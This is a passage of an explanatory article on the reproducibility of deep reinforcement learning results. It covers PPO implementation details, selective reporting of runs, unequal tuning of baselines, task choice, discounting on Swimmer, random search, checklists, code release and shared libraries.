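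That is fair for Humanoid and roughly fair for Hopper, where PPO's average was 142 points higher but the intervals overlap slightly. On Walker2d, PPO-NoClip scored 425 points lower than PPO, and the intervals don't overlap. PPO-NoClip also had a tuning advantage, because the team searched for its best combination of optimizations. So clipping may well help on some tasks, but most of PPO's performance doesn't depend on it.

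One reason is that the clip is a weak restraint. At the start of each round the new and old policies are identical, so ρ equals 1 and the clip has no effect on the first update, however large that update is. If an update pushes ρ past the limit, the clip stops the objective from improving further but doesn't pull the policy back. In the team's Humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded PPO's limit. The average KL divergence still stayed small, but it tended to rise throughout training in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Annealing would produce such a fall because it shrinks the later updates. The learning rates that worked best for PPO-NoClip were also one-eighth to one-fifth of PPO's, so small updates may have provided much of the restraint expected from the clip.

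### Why more seeds would not have helped

More runs reduce the imprecision caused by seed variance, but they can't separate the effects of two things changed at once. PPO's lead of 470 points on Hopper has a margin of error of about 150 with 80 agents per program. With 8,000 agents each, the margin would shrink to about 15, but the estimate would still combine the effect of PPO's step with the effect of the optimizations. Those 16,000 runs would not show that the step contributed only 47 to 99 points.

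The original comparison correctly showed which program scored higher, so anyone who just wanted to train a walking robot could rely on it and use OpenAI's PPO code. Crediting PPO's lead to clipping was a mistake, and it mattered to researchers who wanted to build on the idea. Checking such a causal claim requires changing the proposed cause while holding the rest of the program fixed, preferably both with and without the other changes, because the effect may depend on them. On Humanoid, for example, PPO's step was better than TRPO's without the optimizations and worse with them.

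### PPO's code after 2020

Huang and his co-authors set out to list every detail a programmer would need to match OpenAI's PPO. Their ICLR Blog Track post has 37 entries: 13 that apply to every task, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for agents that choose several actions at once. One is a small constant in the optimizer, the routine that applies the weight updates. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, but the PPO paper doesn't mention it and users can't change it through the program's settings. Another, which looks like a mistake, is that the code counts any later reward as zero when an episode runs out of time. Huang and his co-authors thought this was wrong but copied it to match the original.

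OpenAI's own PPO code also changed over time. PPO scored 275 on Breakout in the original paper, 114 in a 2018 benchmark of a rewritten version, and 409 when Huang and his co-authors ran the version from January 2020. On Hopper, the three versions' scores differed by less than 10 percent.

The catalogue lists the program's details, but its authors chose not to test which ones matter. They cite a large 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which found that annealing helped on four of five tasks, but only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues had found a significant effect, so how much a detail matters seems to depend on the task and the rest of the program.

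The problem continued after the crisis. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different code for the same algorithm as equivalent. They then ran five popular versions of PPO on 56 Atari games, with matching hyperparameters and five agents per game. Three versions beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15 percent. The developers of Tianshou, one of the two weaker versions, traced its results to a misleading example in their repository.

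The three strong versions differed significantly in nine games. With 56 tests, about three such results would appear by chance, but some of these gaps were large. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points and the other two fewer than a million. Episodes in Baselines could run past 108,000 frames, where the others stopped. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit on Baselines, its average fell to 848,000, and the differences on Atlantis and two other games disappeared. The methods of clipping gradients and of averaging them across processes did not matter. Developers of the other two libraries later found inconsistencies in their handling of time limits and value clipping that might explain the remaining differences.

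Hundal and colleagues also repeated three of Islam and colleagues' hyperparameter experiments with different DDPG code. A batch size of 128 was again the best, but the largest network no longer beat all the others, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer had an advantage. They describe these last two results as flipped, but no other setting was clearly better in either case. The earlier advantages could also have disappeared because five runs per setting are too few to detect a real difference.

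### The same details in language models

Many of these details carried over when researchers began to use PPO on language models. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a recipe called PPO-max, which combines the strategies that worked best for each part of PPO. PPO-max clips the value loss, normalizes and clips rewards, and clips gradients globally, so it includes close variants of four of Engstrom and colleagues' nine optimizations.

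Training a language model also requires choices that training a Hopper agent doesn't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that popular open-source tools differ widely in these choices. Some start the value network as a copy of the reward model, and others as a copy of the language model with a new output layer. Early tools adjusted the KL penalty during training to hit a target, while most newer ones keep it fixed.

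In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) catalogued the details of OpenAI's first RLHF code and matched its learning curves almost exactly. For example, the code applies temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, both when generating an answer and when calculating the answer's probabilities. In an informal test that left temperature out of the probability calculation, the model drifted from its starting version faster than expected and performed worse.

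Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt a later OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and listed more than 20 details. One is turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same answer a different probability each time, so PPO's ratio doesn't start at 1 and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Another is giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary that lacks an end marker. The reward model is trained to score a summary only at its end marker, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless.

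Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which rescales each batch of rewards by its standard deviation. A judge model, GPT-3.5, less often preferred summaries from models trained with whitening, but those summaries were also shorter, and GPT-3.5 tended to favour longer ones. Among summaries of similar length, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening.

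## How did tuning and the choice of runs distort published comparisons?

Even with identical code and plenty of seeds, a comparison between two algorithms depends on which runs the researchers average, how much they tune each algorithm, which tasks they pick and how they define success. Deep RL papers often didn't report these choices, and the researchers who made them usually had a new method to promote.

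### Reporting the best runs

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results of seven well-known papers. Five papers used between three and nine runs. The other two, one of which introduced ACKTR, were listed as "top-5" and "top-2, top-3", which means the researchers had trained more agents and averaged only the best.

The list doesn't give the total number of runs in each case, and the size of the bias depends on that number. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true mean, the second best 1.00 and the third 0.66. A paper that averages its best three runs of ten therefore overstates the mean by about 1.07 standard deviations. The overstatement is 0.55 for the best three of five and 1.91 for the best three of fifty.

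Averaging an algorithm's best three runs out of ten, instead of all ten, could raise its reported score by more than the 0.93 standard deviations that separated SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. It would also shrink the error bars, because the standard deviation of the best three runs is typically about half the true one.

Reporting only the best runs distorts results more when runs either succeed or stall. In the earlier example, an algorithm reaches 4,000 half the time and stalls at 1,000 otherwise, so its true average is 2,500. But if it is run ten times, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least three runs will succeed, and a paper that averages the best three will then report 4,000 and omit the failures.

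Reporting only the best run is enough to show that an algorithm can reach a given score. Comparing two algorithms by their best runs is fair only if both had the same number of runs, because the expected maximum rises with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean with five runs and 2.25 with fifty. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the maximum of a noisy quantity is hard to estimate.

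Researchers can also select within a run by reporting the highest point of the learning curve, much as people who build model organisms sometimes pick a checkpoint by hand. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, the rllab version of TRPO had an average return of 3,576 on HalfCheetah and a maximum of 5,197. Four earlier papers had reported returns from 1,914 to 4,855 for TRPO on this task after 500 rounds. The lowest figure was an average and the other three were maximums, so the lowest wasn't comparable with the rest.

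### Tuning one side and not the other

Researchers carefully chose hyperparameters for most new algorithms but often ran the baselines on defaults or on settings from an earlier paper. Henderson and colleagues found that papers often didn't report the range of values tried, so readers couldn't tell how much each algorithm had been tuned.

The choice of network can greatly affect results. PPO on Hopper averaged a return of 2,790 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Both sizes were common in the literature. An agent with a return of 61 falls over almost at once. Each update changed the policy far more with the larger network (the KL divergence was about 34 times as high), so PPO probably needed a lower learning rate or a tighter clip.

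Even when both algorithms use the same network, the choice of network can decide which one wins. On Hopper, PPO beat DDPG by 2,790 to 1,632 with the small network but lost by 1,419 to 61 with the large one. A researcher could easily justify either choice. A fairer test lets each algorithm use the network that suits it, after an equal amount of searching for each.

Reward scale caused a similar problem for DDPG. Several papers multiplied every reward by 0.1 before training DDPG on it and described this as helpful. Henderson and colleagues found that the effect varied between tasks and depended on whether the network normalized its internal values. In one setup on HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01. Factors of 1 or 10 often worked well. Henderson and colleagues recommended tuning the factor whenever DDPG is used as a baseline.

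### Choosing the tasks

Henderson and colleagues ran their four algorithms on four simulated robots with default settings. The table gives the average return of five runs.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

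DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, while TRPO did the opposite. Many of the gaps in between are too small to trust with five runs, but a paper that promoted DDPG and showed only HalfCheetah would have badly misled readers. Henderson and colleagues attributed the pattern to DDPG's difficulty with sudden failures. HalfCheetah is stable, whereas a Hopper that makes one bad exploratory move falls and ends the episode.

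Using more tasks helps, but the winner can still depend on which tasks are chosen. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, using 57 datasets for continuous control tasks, in which an agent sets torques. They then drew thousands of random subsets of the datasets and checked which algorithm won on each subset. With 12 datasets, as many as one influential paper in the area had used, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 24 percent of the time. That fell to 15 percent with 20 datasets and about 10 percent with 25.

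Those error rates assume that researchers pick their tasks at random. Omi and colleagues also searched for favourable subsets and found, for each of three algorithms, a set of 10 to 12 datasets on which it clearly ranked first. They didn't accuse anyone of doing this, but a reader who sees only the final list of tasks can't tell whether it was chosen to favour one algorithm.

Even when the list of tasks is fixed, researchers have to decide how much each task counts. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that an algorithm can come first only because the weighting suits it. Equal weights are a choice too, and the paper cites earlier work in which they led to misleading claims of superhuman play on Atari games. One remedy is to set the weights by solving a game in which one player picks the algorithm and an opponent picks the weights, so that no algorithm can win through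 a lucky weighting alone. This makes the aggregate score noisier, so it takes more runs to tell the algorithms apart.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The Swimmer is a chain of three rods in a liquid, rewarded for its forward speed. An agent that curls up and flails gets a return of about 130, which would place it second in the table above, ahead of PPO, ACKTR and DDPG. A learning curve that climbs to 130 and levels off looks like successful training.

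Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, traced the problem to one hyperparameter. Most deep RL algorithms don't maximize the plain return. They discount later rewards by a factor γ per step:

discounted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the usual γ of 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode counts only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, times as much as one at the start. The first 100 steps account for 63 percent of the total weight. An agent therefore does better by throwing its tail forward for a burst of speed and then getting stuck, because the slow remainder of the episode hardly matters. The algorithms had found the best behaviour for the discounted return, but the papers reported the undiscounted return.

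When Franceschetti and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9999, the final step kept about 90 percent of its weight. TRPO, SAC, TD3 and a fourth algorithm then all scored above 300 on the Swimmer task by swimming like a snake, although two of them were somewhat unstable. In most earlier papers, deep RL had barely reached 100. Researchers who favoured evolutionary methods, which use the whole undiscounted return, had often used the Swimmer to show the weakness of deep RL. Franceschetti and colleagues listed nine papers that compared or combined the two approaches, and argued that readers should disregard those papers' deep RL results on this task. In these papers, one untuned setting in the baseline produced a gap that looked like a basic difference between two families of algorithms.

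The Humanoid task has a related flaw, because its bonus for staying upright is 5 per step, compared with 1 for the Hopper. Standing still for a whole episode therefore yields a return of almost 5,000. Yet one paper set its threshold for success at 2,500 and another at 5,280. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, considered these thresholds meaningless as evidence of walking and used 6,000 instead.

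### Random search against deep RL

Mania and colleagues wanted to know how simple a method could be and still match the published scores. Many researchers believed that randomly changing a policy's weights needed far more experience than policy gradients, which try out different actions. The team's method, augmented random search (ARS), has no neural network. The policy is a table of numbers that multiplies the robot's observations to give the torques, which for the Hopper means 11 × 3 = 33 weights. Each round goes like this:

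1. Draw several random directions δ in which to change the weights M.
2. For each direction, run one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. Keep the directions that led to the highest returns, and discard the rest.
4. Move M along each remaining direction in proportion to the difference between its two returns, divided by the standard deviation of all the returns used.

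The best version of ARS also normalizes the observations. The table compares the highest returns ARS reached, averaged over three seeds, with those of the strongest competing method in each comparison. The figures for the competing methods are approximate because the team took them from earlier papers.

| Task | Steps | ARS | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 120 (TRPO) |
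| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

ARS also took little computing time. On a machine with 48 processors, it reached a reward of 6,000 on the Humanoid task in a median of 21 minutes, while TRPO needed about a day.

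The comparison has some of the faults it was meant to expose. The team chose ARS's hyperparameters based on their performance on the same three seeds reported in the table. During training they subtracted the bonus for staying upright, because ARS otherwise learned to stand still, and the rivals' published scores may have been obtained without that change. The discount factor is now known to explain the Swimmer result, so that result is little evidence about policy gradients.

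ARS took so little computation that the team could check its three-seed results with 100 new seeds. On most tasks about 70 percent of the new runs succeeded, but on Walker2d only 20 percent did, although all three of the original Walker2d runs had reached the target return. At a 20 percent success rate, three runs out of three would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. This calculation is rough because some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, but tuning on the test seeds is the obvious explanation for the difference.

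Mania and colleagues also objected to how the field counted experience. A paper would report that an algorithm solved a task after, say, a million steps, but leave out the steps used to find the hyperparameters. They illustrated this with a simple optimization problem. If the seed is fixed, the first random number is the same in every attempt, so a researcher can keep trying step sizes until one reaches the answer in a single step, but this doesn't show that the method needs only one step on a new problem. ARS benefited from the same effect. Discarding the weaker directions added a setting to tune, and the episodes needed on Walker2d fell from 89,600 to 24,000.

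Random search isn't generally better than deep RL. SAC scored more than twice as high on HalfCheetah, and PPO learned Walker2d much faster. But if random search over 33 weights can match a sophisticated algorithm on Hopper, a high score there is poor evidence that the sophistication was necessary.

### A gain that came from a bias

Fair comparison also changed the accepted explanation for a group of policy-gradient methods. A policy gradient is a noisy estimate, and algorithms make it less noisy by subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the return from the current situation. In 2017 and 2018 several teams proposed baselines that depend on the action as well. Their estimate looks like this:

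gradient = (A − φ) × ∇ log π + ∇(average of φ over actions)

Here φ is the baseline and A is the estimated advantage. Subtracting an action-dependent φ shifts the average gradient, and the second term exactly cancels that shift. In theory the method removes noise without adding bias, and the papers reported faster learning.

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues measured how much of the noise comes from the situations an agent happens to visit, the actions it chooses, and what happens afterwards. A baseline can reduce only the noise from the choice of action, and an ordinary baseline already removes much of that. On the tasks the team tested, learned action-dependent baselines gave no significant further reduction.

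This left the reported gains unexplained, so the team read the code. One of the methods, Q-Prop, divided the first term by its standard deviation, a common way to stabilize training, but not the second. If that standard deviation is 10, the program subtracts a tenth of the baseline's effect but adds back the full effect, so the two no longer cancel and the gradient is biased. Tucker and colleagues applied the division to both terms and ran ten seeds. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the corrected Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO, while the biased version beat both.

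Another paper had reported that its baseline cut the noise by up to six orders of magnitude. Its code used no ordinary baseline for comparison. Leaving one out is normal when the network that predicts returns is accurate, but here that network was poorly trained. When Tucker and colleagues added an ordinary baseline to the same code, the noise fell by a comparable amount.

As with PPO's clip, the programs did learn faster on some tasks, but for a different reason than the papers gave. The correction was unusually cooperative. Four of Q-Prop's five authors signed the new paper, and the team stressed that it could not have done the work without the code the earlier teams had released.

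### Tuning after the crisis

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied one hyperparameter at a time in 126 experiments. In all but seven, the worst value performed more than a standard deviation below the best, yet many papers tuned only two or three hyperparameters.

They also measured how badly tuning can overfit to particular seeds. On Acrobot, a pendulum with two joints, an automatic search found PPO settings that averaged a score of 71 on the tuning seed, where lower is better, but 341 on ten new seeds. Tuning on five seeds instead of one didn't help, and the score rose from 79 to 465. Random search overfit less, with its score rising from 88 to 99 when it used three tuning seeds. A paper that reports a new method on its tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones can therefore show a large gap between two equally good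 algorithms.

Published settings can be a weak baseline even after extensive tuning. The inventors of one algorithm for video games tuned it by hand over 810 runs. When Eimer and colleagues tried three games, the settings a search tool found in 64 runs ranked slightly ahead of the inventors' settings. A team with a better search tool could therefore claim progress over this baseline without having a better algorithm. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and using separate seeds for tuning and testing.

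The 2026 study by Omi and colleagues provides the most evidence on this point, with 162,864 trained policies. Careful tuning changed the order of the algorithms as well as their scores. Simple imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often came near the bottom of earlier rankings, rose to about the middle on continuous control. Results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92 percent of algorithm and dataset pairs. That figure includes many poor settings that nobody would publish, and among the best quarter of settings the two kinds of variation were about equal. Still, running more seeds makes an estimate more precise but does not correct for a badly chosen setting. Most of the improvement from tuning on continuous control came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

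If the ranking of methods depends on the amount of tuning, papers should show how. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) compares two methods whose ranking reverses once researchers can test eight trained policies in the real environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that such testing was widespread and mostly undocumented, even though offline RL is supposed to learn without interacting with the environment. They proposed a standard procedure in which researchers fix a range for each hyperparameter, train policies with random settings from those ranges, and simulate a search that tests one policy for one episode at a time. The researchers then plot the quality of the policy the search would pick after each number of tests.

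At least one recent paper, *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has adopted the procedure. Its new method for guiding a four-legged robot through a maze succeeds 65 percent of the time after one test, 80 percent after 35 and 84 percent after 200. The best tuned competing method reaches 53 percent. These results are far more informative than a single tuned score, but they still depend on the 60 combinations of settings that the researchers chose to include. A narrow range around good values makes any method look easy to tune, so Jackson and colleagues count the range as part of the method and require it to stay the same across datasets.

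## Did checklists, code release and shared libraries last?

In 2017, readers could not see most of these problems because papers left out the code, the range of settings tried and the failed runs. The first reforms therefore aimed to get researchers to disclose this information. Programmers also built shared libraries and test environments so that papers would have fewer details to disclose.

### The first checklist

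When Pineau proposed her checklist in December 2018, she also presented a survey of 50 RL papers published that year at three leading conferences. Ninety percent gave all the hyperparameters for their own algorithm, but only 60 percent did so for the baselines. Fifty-five percent linked to code, 20 percent explained how the researchers had chosen the hyperparameters, and 5 percent tested for significance.

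The checklist had 17 items, 11 of them about experiments. Several addressed failures of the previous two years. Authors had to link to their code with everything needed to run it, give the range of hyperparameters they had considered, and explain any data they had excluded. A team that averaged its best three runs out of ten would have had to mention the other seven. Another item, the "exact number of evaluation runs", was less clearly worded. Researchers who trained one agent and tested it in 100 episodes could truthfully have answered 100.

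None of the checklist's items set a minimum standard. Researchers who trained two agents per algorithm and tuned only their own method would have satisfied the checklist if they disclosed both. It could still help, because readers who know that a result comes from two agents per algorithm can give it less weight.

### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

NeurIPS tried the checklist on accepted papers in January 2019 and made it compulsory for submissions that May. It also adopted a code policy and hosted a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. The table compares code release at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

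| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Allowed | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and counted in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for new algorithms, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

A rise of about 25 percentage points in one year is large, but the new policy can't explain all of it. ICML reached 67 percent in the same year with different rules, and code sharing was probably becoming more common anyway.

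The programme also gave an early sign of how reliable authors' answers were. About 40 percent of authors said they had provided code at submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 percent of those papers. Some authors may have answered wrongly, and some reviewers may have missed a link. Reviewers said code was available in 5,298 survey responses. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315.

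Only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. In 36 percent of submissions, authors said that error bars did not apply, although only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical. Papers with more "yes" answers tended to do better in review, but careful authors probably both tick more boxes and write better papers. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers, and they left open whether the answers were accurate.

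### A compulsory form with few checks

Since 2021, NeurIPS has used a broader paper checklist that also covers ethics and effects on society. It rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as that error bars would have taken too much computation. That example comes from the official instructions, which are reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), an unrelated paper about language models.

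NeurIPS still does not require papers to include code. It requires only a reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, which may be a full description of the algorithm or, for a closed model, some form of limited access. The 2024 checklist item, quoted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), covers all the information needed to reproduce the main results, "regardless of whether the code and data are provided or not". In deep RL, a description is a weak substitute for code. For example, the PPO paper left out code-level optimizations but would probably have seemed to meet this standard in 2017.

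The main objection to such checklists is that authors fill them in and hardly anyone checks the answers. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who made up their results could tick "yes" throughout.

Carelessness is probably more common than fraud, and there is now some data on it. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, uses a checklist that draws on the NeurIPS one and published the answers for all papers accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 of these checklists. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 (15.5 percent) contained at least one contradiction, such as authors saying that they had used no datasets or other research materials but had documented them. The paper's abstract gives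 this figure as 6 percent. When authors answered "no" to an item that applied to them, about 45 percent of their explanations were empty or no longer than ten words.

Word count is a crude measure of whether an explanation is adequate. "One seed, because each run costs $50,000" is only seven words long, but it is sufficient. The questions about experiments also drew the fewest inadequate explanations. The contradictions are harder to excuse, but the form allowed them, and Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling follow-up questions that don't apply. They also found that the sections authors cited to support a "yes" sometimes did not address the question. They describe an earlier study of more than 10,000 submissions in which some authors gave the same answer to every item.

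Defenders reply that checklists are meant for honest but forgetful people. Pineau and colleagues compare them to the lists that pilots and surgeons use to prevent oversights. Even *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* accepts that the NeurIPS checklist reminds authors to think about reproducibility. The defence is a good one for the problems of 2017, which were mostly omissions. But it assumes that authors read the questions, and a noticeable minority at EMNLP seem not to have read them.

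Software could catch some of the careless answers. At NeurIPS 2024, researchers tested a language-model assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with the text of their papers. It could confirm that authors claimed to report error bars, but not that they had calculated them correctly. Checking the calculation requires the code and the results of individual runs.

### Does released code reproduce the results?

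The best evidence that sharing code helps comes from papers that predate the reforms. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and tried to reproduce the other 22, spending up to 40 hours on each without contacting the original researchers. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with both code and data, and five of the 15 with data alone.

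The difference is large, but the groups are small, and a gap this wide in either direction would turn up about 6 percent of the time if sharing code made no difference. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Poor documentation, missing parts and unclear versions in the shared code did not seem to prevent success, as long as Gundersen and colleagues had something to work from. The team at least partly reproduced all four papers that did not specify their random seeds, but this is less reassuring for deep RL, where seeds can matter much more.

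Help from the original researchers may matter as much as their code. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce the results of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code. Raff succeeded with 63.5 percent of the papers overall, 85 percent when the original researchers helped, and 4 percent when they did not reply. Researchers who trusted their own results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the value of their advice. Still, it suggests that many papers left out information their authors could have supplied.

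Code release has lasted. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, found code for 87 percent of a random sample of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers with experiments. The 2019 figure was 74.4 percent, but it included theoretical papers. If 9 percent of the 2019 papers were theoretical and had no code, the rate among the others was about 82 percent. The gap between 82 and 87 percent could easily be chance, because the new sample has only 100 papers.

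Much of the released code is incomplete. Iversen and colleagues built an auditing system in which a language model reads a paper and its code, looks for mismatches, and passes them to a second, adversarial check. Only 8 percent of papers had code that the system could find for every result it traced. The system reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the code. Engstrom and colleagues had found such differences in PPO.

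When 11 machine learning researchers checked 120 of the reported discrepancies, they judged 1.7 percent incorrect and a further 8.3 percent trivial, so most of the discrepancies are probably real. The 8 percent figure needs more caution, because a paper fails that test if the code for one minor table is missing, and the system may overlook code that exists. Partial code is also useful, as the older replication study showed.

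Reading code doesn't show whether running it will reproduce a paper's results. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face organized an attempt to reproduce papers from ICML, in which 1,221 participants used AI coding agents for 19 days. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. In 23 percent, it found at least one claim that the agents had contradicted or disputed.

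Many attempts ran into missing materials or tested a claim on a smaller scale than the original, so these figures don't mean that 88 percent of the papers are wrong. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so the attempts themselves were fairly unreliable. No one ran the same exercise on papers from 2017. Researchers can now get the code for most new papers, but it is still unclear how much more often they can reproduce the results.

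Some recent RL papers release much more than code. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares ways for RL agents to learn with help from an existing controller. Its release includes the tasks, algorithms, experiment scripts, hyperparameters for every task and method, and raw results. With the raw results, readers can recalculate the averages and look for clusters or failed runs, which learning curves in 2017 often hid.

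### The reproducibility challenge

The challenge began in 2018 at ICLR, a third major conference, and was mostly a class exercise in which students chose a paper, tried to reproduce it as their final project and reported the results. Participants signed up for 123 papers at ICLR 2018, 90 at ICLR 2019 and 173 at NeurIPS 2019, where reviewers assessed 84 finished reports. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers that year, so the finished reports covered roughly 6 percent of them. Pineau and colleagues declined to calculate an overall success rate because most reports gave mixed verdicts. The challenge therefore produced detailed checks of individual papers but no measure of whether the field was improving.

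The reproducibility challenge has since become much more formal. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that researchers get little credit for reproducing other people's work because the field rewards novelty. The organizers first published the best reports in ReScience, a specialist journal. In 2023 they moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prestigious journal, and in 2025 they held a separate conference at Princeton. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, and the 16 accepted papers listed in *MLRC 2026* are due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December.

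The 2026 challenge has only 16 papers, compared with 84 reports in 2019, but every 2026 paper first had to pass full review at TMLR, while a 2019 report could be a student's project. Researchers now get more recognition for a replication, but they also have to do more work for it. The challenge therefore checks only a small share of new papers, and a typical author still has little reason to expect it to check their work. Even in the challenge, sharing code is optional, though NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* strongly recommends it.

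### Shared libraries

If everyone uses the same well-tested implementation of PPO, papers no longer need to list its 37 details. OpenAI released Baselines in 2017 partly for this purpose, but later stopped adding features to it. Independent developers then built successors. Stable-Baselines3, which Antonin Raffin and colleagues described in 2021, has automated tests and a common interface for its algorithms. CleanRL, led by Shengyi Huang, who also worked on the PPO catalogue, puts each version of an algorithm in a single file so readers can see every detail in one place.

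Many researchers use these libraries, but the evidence that they made results more consistent is indirect. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues tested several versions of TRPO and got widely different results. The three strongest versions of PPO that Hundal and colleagues tested in 2025 did not differ significantly on most Atari games, although the two studies used different tasks. The two weaker versions also came from popular libraries, so using a well-known library did not guarantee a standard result.

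A library's name also doesn't identify the exact program a researcher ran, because developers change the code, as OpenAI did with PPO. A researcher who writes only "we used Baselines" leaves readers to guess the version. Giving the exact version solves this and takes almost no effort.

Shared code also spreads mistakes. An exact rebuild of OpenAI's PPO, like the one by Huang and his co-authors, reproduces its mistake in handling time limits. Critics of the NeurIPS code policy similarly argued that released code can still be wrong, and that another team may learn more by rebuilding the method from its description. Pineau and colleagues agreed that rebuilding is valuable but replied that mistakes are much easier to find with the code in hand.

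### Versioned environments and random action repeats

The simulated tasks are programs too, and changes to them can affect scores. OpenAI's Gym, released in 2016, gave each task a version number that developers raised whenever a change might alter results. In 2022 Gym's maintainers moved their work to a successor, Gymnasium, under a non-profit called the Farama Foundation, and kept the numbering.

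Version 5 of the walker task shows why version numbers are useful. In earlier versions, the robot's left foot had about twice as much friction as its right. Version 5 gives both feet the same friction, so a paper that compares its own version 5 score with a published version 4 score is comparing results on two slightly different tasks. Readers can spot the difference from the version number, but only if the paper reports it.

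The move to Gymnasium also helped with the time-limit mistake. Older versions of Gym sent the same signal whether a robot had fallen or run out of time. If a Hopper is running well and earning 3 points per step when the episode stops at step 1,000, the rewards it would have earned by continuing are worth about 300 points at a discount factor of 0.99. A program that treats the time limit as a fall counts those rewards as zero, and so learns that running well can suddenly become worthless. Gymnasium sends separate signals for the two cases, though programmers still have to use them correctly.

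On Atari games, the problem was too little randomness. The games are deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses always leads to the same result. In principle, an agent can score well by memorizing one good sequence, without using what is on the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simple remedy called sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 25 percent chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating its previous action. A memorized sequence soon goes wrong, so the agent has to respond to what is happening in the game.

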